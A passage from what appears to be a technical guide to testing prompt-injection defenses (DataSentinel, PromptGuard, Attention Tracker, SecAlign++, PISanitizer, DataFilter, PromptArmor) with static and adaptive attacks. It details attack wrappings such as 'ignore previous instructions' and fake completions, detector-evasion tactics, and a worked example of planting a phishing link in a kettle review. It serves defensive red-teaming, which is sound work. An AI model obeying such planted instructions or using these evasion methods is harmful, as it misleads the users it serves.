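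Nobody can solve this exactly, so Liu and colleagues alternated between the two parts for three rounds. They handled the attacker's part with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses the model's gradients to swap tokens one at a time. It could change only the string joining the document to the injected task. The training data came from 500 news-summarization examples, and their short length may be why DataSentinel blocks so many clean long documents in PIArena.

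DataSentinel was tested on nine published attacks. Six used hand-written text, including the Direct and Combined attacks, and three used gradients. It missed at most 7% of the attacks in any setting and raised almost no false alarms. It was also tested on three attacks designed specifically against it. Two added hand-written text meant to make the detector repeat the key while the backend did the injected task. The third ran GCG on the whole context for 50 steps, with a random stand-in for the key at each step because a real attacker would not know the key. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these three attacks for every target task except sentiment analysis, where it missed 87% when the injected task was also sentiment analysis.

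That exception matters for RAG. When a user asks for a verdict on a text, an attacker who wants a different verdict doesn't need a command. The attacker can supply evidence that changes the verdict, as in knowledge corruption.

The three adaptive attacks only partly covered another possible gap in the detection rule. The detector has to repeat a key, while the backend has to answer a question about a kettle. If an injected instruction applies only to someone describing the kettle, the detector may well repeat the key because the instruction doesn't apply to its task, and the backend may still comply. Testers should include injections that depend on the user's question.

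#### PromptGuard and PIGuard

PromptGuard is a classifier that Meta fine-tuned from DeBERTa, a small model that reads text but doesn't generate any. It labels the context as benign, injection or jailbreak. PIGuard is also a fine-tuned classifier. *PISmith* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, describes it as adding a strategy against over-defense, the flagging of harmless text because it resembles an attack.

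Both classifiers depend on an injected prompt resembling the ones in their training data. They don't check whether an LLM would obey the passage, so they may flag a crude command that every modern model ignores and miss a polite sentence that most models follow.

Testers using PromptGuard should report its version and which labels they count as an alarm. When Liu and colleagues counted both "injection" and "jailbreak", PromptGuard flagged 60% to 100% of clean samples, depending on the task.

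These classifiers should be tested separately on long texts. Classifiers of this size can usually process only a few hundred tokens at a time, so the surrounding software has to split a longer text or drop part of it. On PassageRetrieval, the dataset with the longest contexts in PIArena, the Combined attack succeeded in 59% of cases both with PromptGuard and with no defense. On the short contexts of SQuAD v2, PromptGuard stopped practically all of these attacks. Geng and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it would be expected if most of the long text never reached the classifier. Placing the same injection at the start and then at the end of a long document would test this explanation.

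#### Attention Tracker

Attention Tracker looks inside the backend LLM. Before an LLM writes a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it has read so far. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that in certain heads this weight moves away from the user's instruction and toward the injected one when an attack is present. They measure the effect with a focus score:

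FS = (1/|H|) Σ_{a∈H} Σ_{i∈I_t} α_i(a)

H is the set of chosen heads, and α_i(a) is the weight that head a gives to token i of the target instruction just before the model writes its first token. If FS falls below a threshold t, the software rejects the input. The model computes these weights anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. It requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models rarely give.

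To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by appending one basic command to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head only if its attention to the instruction was clearly higher on the clean sentences, with a gap of at least four standard deviations on each side:

μ_clean − 4σ_clean > μ_attack + 4σ_attack

In Llama 3, about 0.3% of the heads passed.

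Attention Tracker was tested against the plain injected task, an "ignore" phrase, special characters such as line breaks, the Combined attack, and deepset's public collection of injections. On five open models, its AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00. AUC does not depend on a particular threshold, but a working system needs one. In PIArena, Geng and colleagues ran every defense with its default settings, and Attention Tracker rejected nearly every clean RAG context. Its near-zero ASR there therefore shows mainly that the threshold was wrong for those contexts. Testing the mechanism itself would require resetting the threshold on clean contexts from the system under test before running the attacks.

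Attacks that draw little attention away from the instruction are the ones to try against a sensible threshold. Hung and colleagues found that attacks with higher success rates also drew more attention away from the instruction, so a weaker attack may stay above the threshold and still work some of the time. An injection that poses as part of the answer to the user's question might be even harder to detect, since the model has to attend to the question to use the injected text.

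### Training the model to ignore documents

SecAlign++ is PIArena's name for a training recipe from *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). The defended system has no separate filter, so the backend reads the whole prompt, including the injected text, and should answer as if that text were not there.

Each training example combines two ordinary ones. In one example from the paper, the user asks for a recipe and the document contains the word "Omelette", to which the software adds a question from elsewhere about the origins of yoga. The preferred response, y_w, is the recipe, and the rejected response, y_l, answers the question about yoga. The original model writes both responses itself, from the clean prompt and from the injected question alone. Training then minimizes a loss known as direct preference optimization (DPO):

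L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the contaminated prompt, π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability under the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the recipe relative to the yoga answer, compared with the original model. The constant β scales this comparison. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) sets β to 0.1 when applying the same training method to protect a system that reads text from the public.

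The defense depends on the application putting retrieved documents in a separate "input" role, and on the software stripping out any special markers that a document could use to pose as the user. A RAG system that pastes its passages into the user's message gets little of this protection, because the model was trained to distrust text in the input role. The tester should check how the real application builds its prompts before trusting a published ASR. The undefended baseline should be the same model before this training.

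Chen and colleagues tested the recipe on six prompt injection benchmarks, with up to six ways of wrapping the injected task. Their 70-billion-parameter model had an ASR below 10% on every benchmark under these static attacks. On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, its ASR was 0.5% under static attacks and 47.1% under GCG. The undefended model's ASR under GCG was 98.1%, so training helped even though it included no gradient attacks. A static test alone would still have badly overstated the model's strength. Chen and colleagues say the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. *SecAlign* (2024), which introduced the earlier version, does not present it as a standalone solution either.

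An attacker usually sees only the final answer. If the link is missing, they can't tell how close the attempt came to succeeding unless they have a copy of the model and can check its output probabilities.

### Cleaning the context

The remaining defenses edit the context before passing it to the backend. The shop's customers would not see the edited text, but Geng and colleagues give their adaptive attack access to it, which shows whether the defense removed the injection or the backend ignored it. A real attacker could get similar information about PISanitizer and DataFilter, because the code for the first and the model for the second are public, and running them shows which words survive.

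#### PISanitizer

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the context to a separate open model and tells it to follow any instructions it finds there. The model generates a single token, and the software measures how much attention that token gives to each token of the context. The software groups neighboring tokens, because an injected instruction usually spans several words. It then deletes the stretches with high attention and passes the rest to the backend with the user's question. This takes about 1.8 seconds on a context of a few thousand tokens.

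The paper argues that this puts the attacker in a dilemma, because the more strongly an instruction compels a model, the more attention it attracts and the more likely the software is to delete it. The argument assumes that an instruction affects the sanitizing model and the backend model equally, but the two have different prompts. The sanitizing model is told to follow any instruction it finds, while the backend is answering a question about a kettle. A sentence that looks like a fact about the kettle's warranty might change the backend's answer without standing out to the sanitizing model. This would explain why, in PIArena, the Direct attack, which adds no attention-grabbing text around its instruction, gets past PISanitizer more often than the Combined attack does.

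The PISanitizer paper reports ASRs close to 0 and robustness to gradient-based and "strong adaptive" attacks. PIArena's five authors all worked on PISanitizer too, and their later Strategy attack beat it in most cases. Differences in datasets and models may account for some of the gap, but the simplest explanation is that the earlier adaptive attacks were too weak. If the people who know a defense best can overestimate it this much, readers need to know what the adaptive attacks did before relying on a claim of robustness to them.

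#### DataFilter

DataFilter is a fine-tuned LLM that reads the user's instruction together with the data and writes out a clean copy of the data. According to *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, having the instruction helps the filter keep harmless commands, such as those in an email listing the week's tasks. Each training example pairs a clean or contaminated input with the output the filter should produce.

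The design relies on the assumption that every prompt injection contains instructions phrased as imperatives. This assumption is weak because a notice that customers now register their warranty at a certain address contains no imperative, yet could still cause the address to appear in the answer.

In its own tests, the paper used the plain injected task, "ignore" phrases, fake replies that make the user's task look finished, two extensions of the fake reply, and injections that mention the user's task. The highest ASRs on each of three benchmarks averaged 2.2%. The paper left out gradient attacks because they are hard to mount against closed models, which DataFilter is mainly meant to protect.

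DataFilter can also lose or alter legitimate text because it writes out the whole document again. On PassageRetrieval, its clean utility was 0.34, compared with 1.0 with no defense, so this probably happened to much of the text. A low ASR on long documents may therefore mean only that DataFilter dropped the injection along with much of the other content.

#### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (2025) describes software that prompts an ordinary LLM, with no extra training, to check whether the data contains an injected prompt and, if so, to extract the injected text. The software then removes that text. The LLM can detect an injection from instruction-like wording or from a mismatch between the passage and the user's task, but both clues are weak when the injection fits the topic and sounds like the document. The LLM also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can write part of it to try to make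 the LLM report no injection.

Published results for PromptArmor differ widely. In the DataFilter paper's tests, its ASR averaged 5.9% over three benchmarks, including SEP, so its ASR on SEP alone was at most about 18%. Geng and colleagues measured 69% on SEP, barely below the 72% with no defense. The two versions of PromptArmor therefore cannot have been equally strong. The most likely difference is the model that did the checking, so an ASR for PromptArmor means little unless the checking model is named.

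### Why training on a template can teach the template

Training a classifier reinforces whatever separates the attacks from the clean text in its training data. If every attack contains the phrase "ignore your previous instructions" and no clean text does, the classifier can get a perfect training score by recognizing that phrase. Training then does not reward it for learning the more general rule that a document should not contain instructions to the model.

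Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to compare with DataSentinel by fine-tuning an LLM on 500 clean texts and 500 texts containing the Combined attack. The classifier missed between 20% and 55% of NeuralExec attacks, whose wording comes from a gradient search, depending on the injected task. It also wrongly flagged more than half of the clean texts as attacks in six of the seven target tasks.

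A model trained to ignore injections can also learn where they appear. The original SecAlign always placed the training injections at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model this way, it learned to ignore the last instruction in the prompt, even when that instruction came from the user. Asked to read a notice from a landlord and adjust a rent payment, it returned nothing. Its utility on AgentDojo was 15.5%. Utility rose to 84.5% when they put 45% of the training injections at the beginning of the data and 45% at the end, with fake replies making up the other 10%. The ASR on AgentDojo was 0% with the fixed position and 1.9% with the mixed ones, so a comparison based on ASR alone would have slightly favored the less useful model.

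Defenses trained on simple attacks can also work against attacks that weren't in their training. The model trained with mixed positions resisted injections in the middle of news articles, although its training data had none there. The ASR fell from 52.9% without the defense to 0%. Hung and colleagues chose their attention heads using a single "ignore" command, and the same heads responded to other attacks on other datasets. Choosing a few heads leaves much less room to memorize a phrase than adjusting billions of parameters does.

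A tester should get the list of attacks a defense was trained on and report results on those separately from the rest. Rewording a training attack may not be enough to make it count as a new one. The DataFilter paper kept some "ignore" phrases out of training and used them only for testing. This is good practice, but it only checks whether the filter recognizes new wordings of a type of attack it was trained on.

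### Defenses that restrict actions

Another group of defenses limits what the model can do after an attacker hijacks it. CaMeL uses the user's request to determine which steps the system should take and where data may flow, then enforces security policies on each action. Information-flow control tracks which data came from untrusted sources and keeps it from triggering sensitive operations. If the shop's assistant could issue refunds, such a system could stop a customer review from causing one. But if the assistant only answers questions, there is no action to block, and the harm is in the text of the answer. Geng and colleagues name question answering and summarization in the PISanitizer paper as tasks to which these defenses do not generally apply. A simple output rule can still help in some cases. Allowing links only to the shop's own website would stop the phishing link, but not the false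 statement that the kettle has no automatic switch-off.

### Matching attacks to mechanisms

Evaluators should test every defense against the Direct and Combined attacks, and should also test defenses for question-answering systems against knowledge corruption. The table lists the additional attacks to use for each defense mechanism. A "feedback rewriting" attack revises its wording after each failure, as the Strategy attack does. A learned attack uses a language model trained to write injections.

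| Mechanism | What the attacker can see | Attacks to add |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer check (DataSentinel) | Refusal message | Injections tied to the user's question; gradient attacks on the detector and backend together |
| Trained classifier (PromptGuard, PIGuard) | Refusal message | Feedback rewriting; human-written attacks without stock phrases; injections late in long documents |
| Attention to the instruction (Attention Tracker) | Refusal message | After resetting the threshold: feedback rewriting toward quieter wording; gradient attacks that keep the focus score high |
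| Preference training (SecAlign++) | Final answer only | Gradient attacks; learned attacks; fake role markers |
| Deletion by attention (PISanitizer) | Cleaned text, if run locally | Feedback rewriting toward factual wording; gradient attacks on the sanitizer and backend together |
| Trained filter (DataFilter) | Cleaned text, if run locally | Injections without imperatives; feedback rewriting; gradient attacks, which its own paper left out |
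| Prompted checker (PromptArmor) | Cleaned text, if run locally with the same checking model | Injected tasks that fit the document; learned or human-written text aimed at the checking model |

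## Static attacks: Direct and Combined

Liu and colleagues described five static attacks in one notation and compared them. All five plant the same injected task and differ only in the text that precedes it. Every defense should be tested against two of them, Direct and Combined.

### One task, five wrappings

In this notation, an injected task consists of an instruction, I_s, and whatever data the instruction needs, x_s. If the attacker wants the model to classify a sentence, that sentence is x_s. The kettle review only tells the model to send readers to a website, so its x_s is empty. The naive attack, which Geng and colleagues call Direct, adds the two parts to the end of the context:

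C′ = C ⊕ I_s ⊕ x_s

The Combined attack puts four more pieces in between:

C′ = C ⊕ c ⊕ r ⊕ c ⊕ i ⊕ I_s ⊕ x_s

Here c is a special character such as a line break, r is a fake response to the user's task, and i is a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Each of the other three attacks uses just one of these.

| Attack | Text before the injected task | What it is meant to do |
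|---|---|---|
| Naive (Direct) | None | Get the model to treat the task as one more instruction |
| Escape characters | c | Suggest that the document has ended and something new begins |
| Context ignoring | i | Make the model drop the user's task |
| Fake completion | r | Make the model believe that the user's task is finished |
| Combined | c, r, c, i | All of the above |

The second c in Combined separates the fake response from the sentence that follows it. An attacker who knows the user's task can write a fitting fake response, such as a short summary if the user asked for one. Liu and colleagues used a generic statement that the task was complete. Their Combined attack therefore requires no knowledge of the user's question, the application's instructions or the model, and the kettle reviewer could paste it into a review unchanged.

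### The 2024 benchmark

The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on ten models, from open models with 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4, and also tested ten defenses. They used seven ordinary text tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarization, as both the user's task and the attacker's. For each of the 49 combinations, they drew 100 random pairs of a user's text and an attacker's text. When both tasks were of the same kind, they chose texts with different correct labels so they could tell from the output whose task the model had done.

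Their measure differs a little from ASR because it scores the output as an answer to the injected task. If a hijacked model gives a wrong label, the attack counts as a failure. For grammar correction and summarization, the measure is overlap with a reference text. Even when given these two tasks directly, GPT-4 scored only 0.54 and 0.41, respectively.

| Model | Naive | Escape characters | Context ignoring | Fake completion | Combined |
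|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The 0.75 is the average of their results for the seven target tasks. Combined was the most effective attack on both models, followed by fake completion. Apparently, telling a model that its task was finished worked better than telling it to disregard the task.

GPT-4 averaged about 0.76 on the same tasks when prompted normally, so Combined, at about 0.75, nearly matched the model's normal performance. But the naive attack already reached 0.62, so the additional tricks added only 0.13. The models of 2023 would follow almost any instruction they found in a document, which left little room for those tricks to improve the attack.

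None of the ten defenses was good enough. Paraphrasing the context before the model read it cut the Combined attack's score from 0.75 to 0.21 but lowered clean utility by 0.14. The *sandwich defense*, which repeats the user's instruction after the context, left the score at 0.46. Known-answer detection, the method that DataSentinel builds on, did best and missed about 4% of the Combined attacks.

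Except in one follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the defenses only against Combined. This is a natural shortcut when Combined is the strongest attack on undefended models, but it assumes that a defense doesn't change how the attacks rank.

### When the weaker attack is the harder test

The follow-up experiment showed that this assumption was wrong. With sentiment analysis as the injected task, known-answer detection caught every Combined attack, but it missed 53% of the naive attacks when the user's task was grammar correction and 29% when it was summarization. It missed even more of the context-ignoring attacks, 76% and 40% respectively. The naive attacks it missed in the grammar case were still dangerous, since the model answered the injected task correctly 75% of the time.

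Liu and colleagues concluded that attacks with escape characters, including Combined, reliably override the instruction to repeat the secret key, so the detector flags them. The injected task alone often hijacked the answer without overriding that instruction.

PIArena shows the same thing on a larger scale. The last two columns of the table show each ASR divided by the ASR of the same attack with no defense, a rough measure of how much of the attack's success remains.

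| Defense | ASR, Combined | ASR, Direct | Combined surviving | Direct surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.56 | 100% | 100% |
| PISanitizer | 0.04 | 0.11 | 6% | 20% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.07 | 0.04 | 10% | 7% |
| DataFilter | 0.22 | 0.37 | 31% | 66% |
| PromptArmor | 0.58 | 0.50 | 81% | 89% |
| DataSentinel | 0.12 | 0.26 | 17% | 46% |
| PromptGuard | 0.25 | 0.30 | 35% | 54% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
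| PIGuard | 0.22 | 0.27 | 31% | 48% |

Without a defense, Combined beats Direct on all 13 datasets. With PISanitizer, Direct beats Combined on all 13. The average ASR reverses in the same way for DataFilter, DataSentinel, PromptGuard and PIGuard. PromptArmor also removes a larger share of the Combined attacks than of the Direct ones, though too few for the order to change. (The text of the PIArena paper gives DataFilter's ASRs as 52% and 51%. Those figures are its utilities under the two attacks.)

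This is probably because the wrapping makes the model more likely to obey and also makes the planted text look less like the document around it. Only the first effect matters when there is no defense. A defense that searches the context for injections benefits from the second, since a bare instruction about kettle warranties stands out much less in a kettle review.

Geng and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their results for the two trained classifiers fit this account well. On SQuAD v2 and the three Dolly datasets, which have short contexts, PromptGuard's average ASR is 0.01 for Combined and 0.29 for Direct. On the six datasets with long documents, it is 0.47 for Combined and 0.37 for Direct, so Combined is more successful than Direct, as it is with no defense. PIGuard shows the same pattern. The classifiers probably never process much of a long document, so the wrapping would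 reveal an attack only when it falls in the part they read.

For PISanitizer and DataFilter, the explanation is a guess based on how they work. The effect is large for DataFilter, at least, which removes most of the wrapped injections on SQuAD v2 but hardly any of the bare ones. Compared with the undefended model, it lowers ASR from 0.97 to 0.24 against Combined, but only from 0.86 to 0.74 against Direct.

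SecAlign++ is the exception, and its training may be the reason. In the recipe that Chen and colleagues describe in the Meta-SecAlign paper, 90% of the training injections are bare tasks with no wrapping, so Direct is the attack this model knows best. (The percentages for SecAlign++ are also less reliable than the others, since the defense is a retrained model and not a filter in front of the same one.)

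#### A reversal that recognition cannot explain

The sandwich defense repeats the user's instruction after the context, whether or not the context contains an attack. Even so, the ranking changed in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested instructions planted in the retrieved text of 2,000 question-answering cases. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B.

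| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, sandwich defense |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.55% | 0.45% |
| Context ignoring | 53.35% | 9.35% |
| Escape characters | 88.25% | 49.55% |
| Fake completion | 75.30% | 7.30% |
| Combined | 86.00% | 21.25% |

Escape characters and Combined were about equally strong without the sandwich defense, but with it, escape characters alone succeeded more than twice as often as Combined. Testing the defense only with Combined would therefore have understated the ASR that a simpler attack achieves.

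Fake completion and context ignoring lost much of their success under the sandwich defense, but the naive attack lost an even larger share, though it refers to no earlier task. So the losses probably can't be fully explained by the fact that r and i refer to an earlier task while the user's task now comes last. The escape attack differs slightly from the one in the 2024 benchmark, because one version uses characters that stand for deleting the preceding text. Those characters may account for part of the gap.

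Escape characters were also stronger than Combined on Llama-3.1-8B, at 22.90% against 9.55%. But Combined was stronger on Qwen2-7B, at 34.60% against 14.00%, and on Llama-3-8B when the user was the attacker, at 49.51% against 20.67% on a different set of tasks. The best static attack therefore depends on the model and the task as well as the defense, so nobody can pick it in advance.

The same paper reports a more extreme case with one of its new defenses, which are built from attack techniques. This defense adds a fake response after the context and then repeats the user's instruction. Against it, the Combined attack succeeded in 0.10% of cases on Llama-3-8B, while the escape-character attack succeeded in 17.70%.

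Running all five attacks is therefore worth the small extra effort. Several of them differ by only one component, so the results also help show what a defense responds to. If a classifier lets through a quarter of the Direct attacks and none of the context-ignoring ones, it is probably reacting to the sentence about ignoring instructions, and a paraphrase of that sentence is the next thing to try.

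### The Direct attack on different models

Some developers rely on the model itself to resist injections. Geng and colleagues tested the Direct attack on ten models with no added defense, using the 200 cases from SQuAD v2.

| Model | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.65 |
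| Qwen3-30B | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.57 |

With 200 cases, the margin of error is around five or six percentage points for most of these ASRs, so the order of the lower half of the table means little. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ASR clearly differs from the others, and the model also kept answering the user. If both of its figures are shares of the same answers, about 90% or more of its hijacked answers also counted as correct. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini specifically to resist prompt injection and served GPT-5 behind several layers of defense, yet an undisguised instruction worked on both models in at least 70% of cases.

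The developers of the leading closed models in this table have since replaced them, so these late 2025 results are little help in choosing a model now.

#### Are static attacks obsolete?

A November 2026 report from Google DeepMind seems to contradict these numbers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write that static attacks on simple tool-using agents had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025. Direct is the simplest static attack, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all came out after mid-2025.

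Differences in the attacker's goal could explain the contradiction. In most agent benchmarks, the injected task is an openly malicious action that the model must carry out with a tool. In PIArena, it is a few extra words in an answer, such as a product recommendation, which may not look harmful. A model could easily refuse the first kind of task and go along with the second.

Comparing the same model across benchmarks gives this explanation some support. The Direct attack had an ASR of 0.92 against GPT-4o on SQuAD v2, but the attack on the agent benchmark AgentDojo had an ASR of 0.42, even though it included persuasive wrapping. Chen and colleagues' results on six other benchmarks allow a wider comparison for Llama 3.3 70B.

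| Test of undefended Llama 3.3 70B | What the attacker wants | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | Text | 99.7% |
| AlpacaFarm | Text | 95.7% |
| PIArena, Direct on SQuAD v2 | Text | 86% |
| TaskTracker | Text | 19.6% |
| InjecAgent | Tool call | 53.8% |
| AgentDojo | Tool call | 14.7% |
| WASP, attack begun | Action on a website | 20.2% |
| WASP, attack completed | Action on a website | 2.4% |

The three highest figures are for text and the two lowest are for actions. But TaskTracker and InjecAgent don't fit this pattern, and the tests differ in far more than the attacker's goal.

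WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, points to a second explanation. The model started the attacker's task in 20.2% of cases and finished it in 2.4%. The low completion rate may be largely due to the difficulty of completing several steps on a website, rather than resistance to the injection.

A third explanation is where the planted text appears in the model's input. An agent usually receives planted text as tool output. If the models tested in PIArena received the instruction and the context together in a user message, their training to distrust tool output would not have applied. This explanation is the most useful of the three for a RAG developer, because it would mean that the same model becomes safer when the software labels retrieved passages properly.

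Kurakin and colleagues built a dataset that could help separate these effects. Their attacker tries to get the model to make one harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the user is booking a tutor. Like Geng and colleagues, they chose harmless goals so that a model refusing to do damage would not be counted as resisting prompt injection. But they ran only adaptive attacks on this dataset. The missing experiment would run Direct on a current model with four kinds of injected task: harmless text, harmful text, a harmless tool call and a harmful tool call. Repeating it with the document in the user's message and then in a tool's output would also test the third explanation.

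Until someone does this, saturated agent benchmarks are poor evidence that a question-answering assistant is safe. Newer models seem to resist much better in some settings. Kurakin and colleagues report that when testers replay attacks written for a public contest against AI agents, fewer than 1% succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Replayed attacks are static, but these had already worked on other models, so they are a harder static test than Direct. The test still concerns agents, and the DeepMind team's own adaptive attack found injections that worked on every model it tested. A shop that wants to know how its assistant handles a bare instruction in a review has to run Direct on the model it uses today.

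### What static tests are good for

Even with results like these, static attacks are worth running before adaptive ones, mainly because they need fewer answers from the defended system. Running Direct and Combined on all 1,700 PIArena cases takes 3,400 answers, plus the judge's verdicts, whereas an adaptive attack may need many answers for a single case. If Direct already breaks a defense in half the cases, the tester can send the defense back to its developers without running a more elaborate attack.

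Static attacks are also much easier to repeat than adaptive ones. Kurakin and colleagues say that researchers can reproduce almost none of the published adaptive attackers when a new model comes out, because developers fear misuse and keep the code or the attacking model private. The one open-source adaptive attacker they could use broke only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Anyone can run Direct with a text file, though the results will still vary somewhat if the model samples its answers at random. To limit this variation, Liu and colleagues fixed the random seed for open models and used a low temperature, which reduces randomness, for closed ones.

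This makes static attacks well suited to regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that used to work. Suppose the shop runs Direct on the same 200 cases every time it changes the model, the prompt or the software that loads documents. Before an update, 8 attacks succeed, and afterwards 24 do. Because the cases and wording stay the same, the tester can compare results case by case and might find that 18 attacks newly succeed and 2 no longer do. If each changed result were equally likely to be a new success or a new failure, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,500 updates, so the update almost certainly made things worse. The cause may be a minor change, such as the new software putting retrieved passages in the user's message.

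The same comparison would be harder to interpret with an adaptive attack, because the attacker would write different text before and after the update. A change in ASR could then reflect luck in the attacker's search.

A successful static attack is also conclusive, because a real attacker could copy the sentence that worked. A run without successes is much weaker evidence, because even if none of 200 Direct attacks succeeds, the true success rate of that attack on similar cases could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

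Static attacks also become less useful with age. The five templates have been public for years, and developers can train on them, deliberately or not. If a defense's ASR against Combined falls from 0.20 to 0.01 between versions, the defense may have become more robust, or its training data may now include the template. A tester can check with a private set of wrappings that serve the same functions as c, r and i in different words. If the ASR is 0.01 on the public template and 0.20 on the private ones, the defense has learned the template. Other laboratories cannot verify the private result, because the set must stay private to be useful, so it makes sense to publish both ASRs.

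Liu and colleagues called their five attacks a "minimal baseline" for future defenses, and that is still a fair description. A defense that fails against them needs more work before it is tested against an attacker who can adapt to it.

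## The adaptive Strategy attack

PIArena's adaptive attack, Strategy, uses a language model to keep rewriting the injected prompt until the defended system does the injected task or the attempts run out. Geng and colleagues argue that defenses tested only on fixed templates give a false sense of security, and in their tests most defenses do much worse against Strategy than against static attacks. But Strategy combines better wording, many attempts and feedback from the defense, and a tester can't interpret the scores without knowing how much each contributes.

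### How the attack works

The attacker model rewrites the injected prompt. For each test case, it receives the injected task, the user's exact question and the end of the context, but no description of the defense.

In phase 1, the attacker model works through ten strategies, each a prompt with instructions for disguising the injected task. Five strategies present the task as an official notice about the document, such as an update or a correction. Three hide it in what looks like technical markup, and two write it as ordinary content. Geng and colleagues point out that strategy lists for jailbreaking mostly alter characters or obscure meaning to get a request past safety filters. An injected prompt also has to displace the user's task, so most of the ten strategies tie the injected task to the user's question.

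The attacker model writes N candidates for each strategy. PIArena inserts each candidate into the context, runs the defended system and has a judge decide whether the answer carries out the injected task. It stops testing a case after the first success.

If every candidate fails, phase 2 begins. PIArena classifies each failure and tells the attacker model how to revise the text.

| Kind of failure | How PIArena recognizes it | What the attacker model is to do |
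|---|---|---|
| Detected or removed | The system returns a refusal message, or a judge finds that the cleaned context no longer contains the injection | Make the text subtler |
| Ignored | The defense let the text through, but the answer doesn't carry out the injected task | Make the text more forceful |
| Unclear | Neither description fits | Infer why the text failed and get around the defense |

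By these definitions, the last row should never apply, because any failed text that the defense neither detected nor removed counts as ignored. The row makes sense only for an attacker who cannot tell removed text from ignored text. A reviewer attacking a shop that uses PISanitizer would be in that position, because the shop's customers never see the cleaned text, whereas PIArena's attack has access to it.

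#### One case through both phases

Suppose the shop uses PIGuard, a customer asks whether the kettle switches itself off, and the injected task is to send the reader to a website for a warranty check. With N = 1, the attacker model writes ten candidates. PIGuard flags six, and the assistant refuses to answer. The other four reach the backend model, which answers the question without including the link. All ten fail, so the attack moves to phase 2.

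One of the four ignored candidates was written as an update to the product page. PIArena prompts the attacker model to make it more forceful, and the new version requires any answer to include the website. PIGuard flags it. The attacker model is then prompted to make it subtler, so it drops the requirement and mentions the website as a detail of the warranty. This version passes PIGuard, and the assistant answers that the kettle switches off and adds the link. The judge counts this as a success, and the case ends.

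This candidate needed two revisions because subtler text is harder to detect but easier for the backend to ignore. The case took at least 12 queries, ten in phase 1 and two for the revisions. In the ASR, it counts the same as a Direct attack that worked the first time.

### Counting the queries

A query is one run of the defended system on one injected prompt. Phase 1 uses at most N queries for each of ten strategies, and each round of phase 2 uses at most 20. If there are K rounds, the largest number of queries for one case is

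Q_max = 10N + 20K

The calls to the attacker model and the judge come on top of this.

Geng and colleagues report that, on the 200 question-answering cases from Dolly, the attack averaged from 1.0 iterations per case against PromptArmor to 4.6 against SecAlign++. Their analysis of iteration counts doesn't give N or K, but the averages narrow down the possible values of K.

The attack stops only when it succeeds or reaches its limit, so every failed case should use the maximum number of iterations. Against SecAlign++, the ASR on these cases was 0.30, so 70% of them failed. With a limit of seven iterations, the failed cases alone would contribute 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 to the average, which is more than the reported 4.555. The limit must therefore be six or lower. It must also be at least five, because otherwise the average could not exceed four. (This assumes that the iteration counts and the ASR come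 from the same run.)

A failed case goes through all ten strategies, which takes at least ten queries, but uses at most six iterations, so an iteration can't be a single query. The most natural reading is that the first iteration covers phase 1 and each later one is a round of phase 2. K would then be 4 or 5, and the maximum number of queries for one case would be 10N + 80 or 10N + 100. With N = 1, that is 90 or 110 queries. N can't be determined from the averages, so anyone who runs the attack should report N and K from their own configuration alongside the ASR.

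Even an average of 1.0 iterations could mean ten or more queries per case, depending on N and on whether the software stops partway through a batch, so "1.0 to 4.6 iterations" may involve many more attempts than it suggests. A shop might notice someone asking the same question about a kettle 90 times while editing a review.

The attack is quick to run, averaging about 8 seconds per case when the software processes many cases together. At that rate, all 1,700 PIArena cases would take just under four hours for one defense, or about 34 hours for all eight defenses and the undefended model. The time will vary with the hardware, the length of the documents and how quickly the attack succeeds.

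### Average results

The table compares the ASR under Combined with the ASR under Strategy, averaged over all 13 datasets. The last two columns give the Strategy ASR for the four datasets with short contexts (SQuAD v2 and the three from Dolly) and the six with long documents.

| Defense | Combined, all | Strategy, all | Strategy, short contexts | Strategy, long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
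| PISanitizer | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| DataFilter | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| PromptArmor | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| DataSentinel | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
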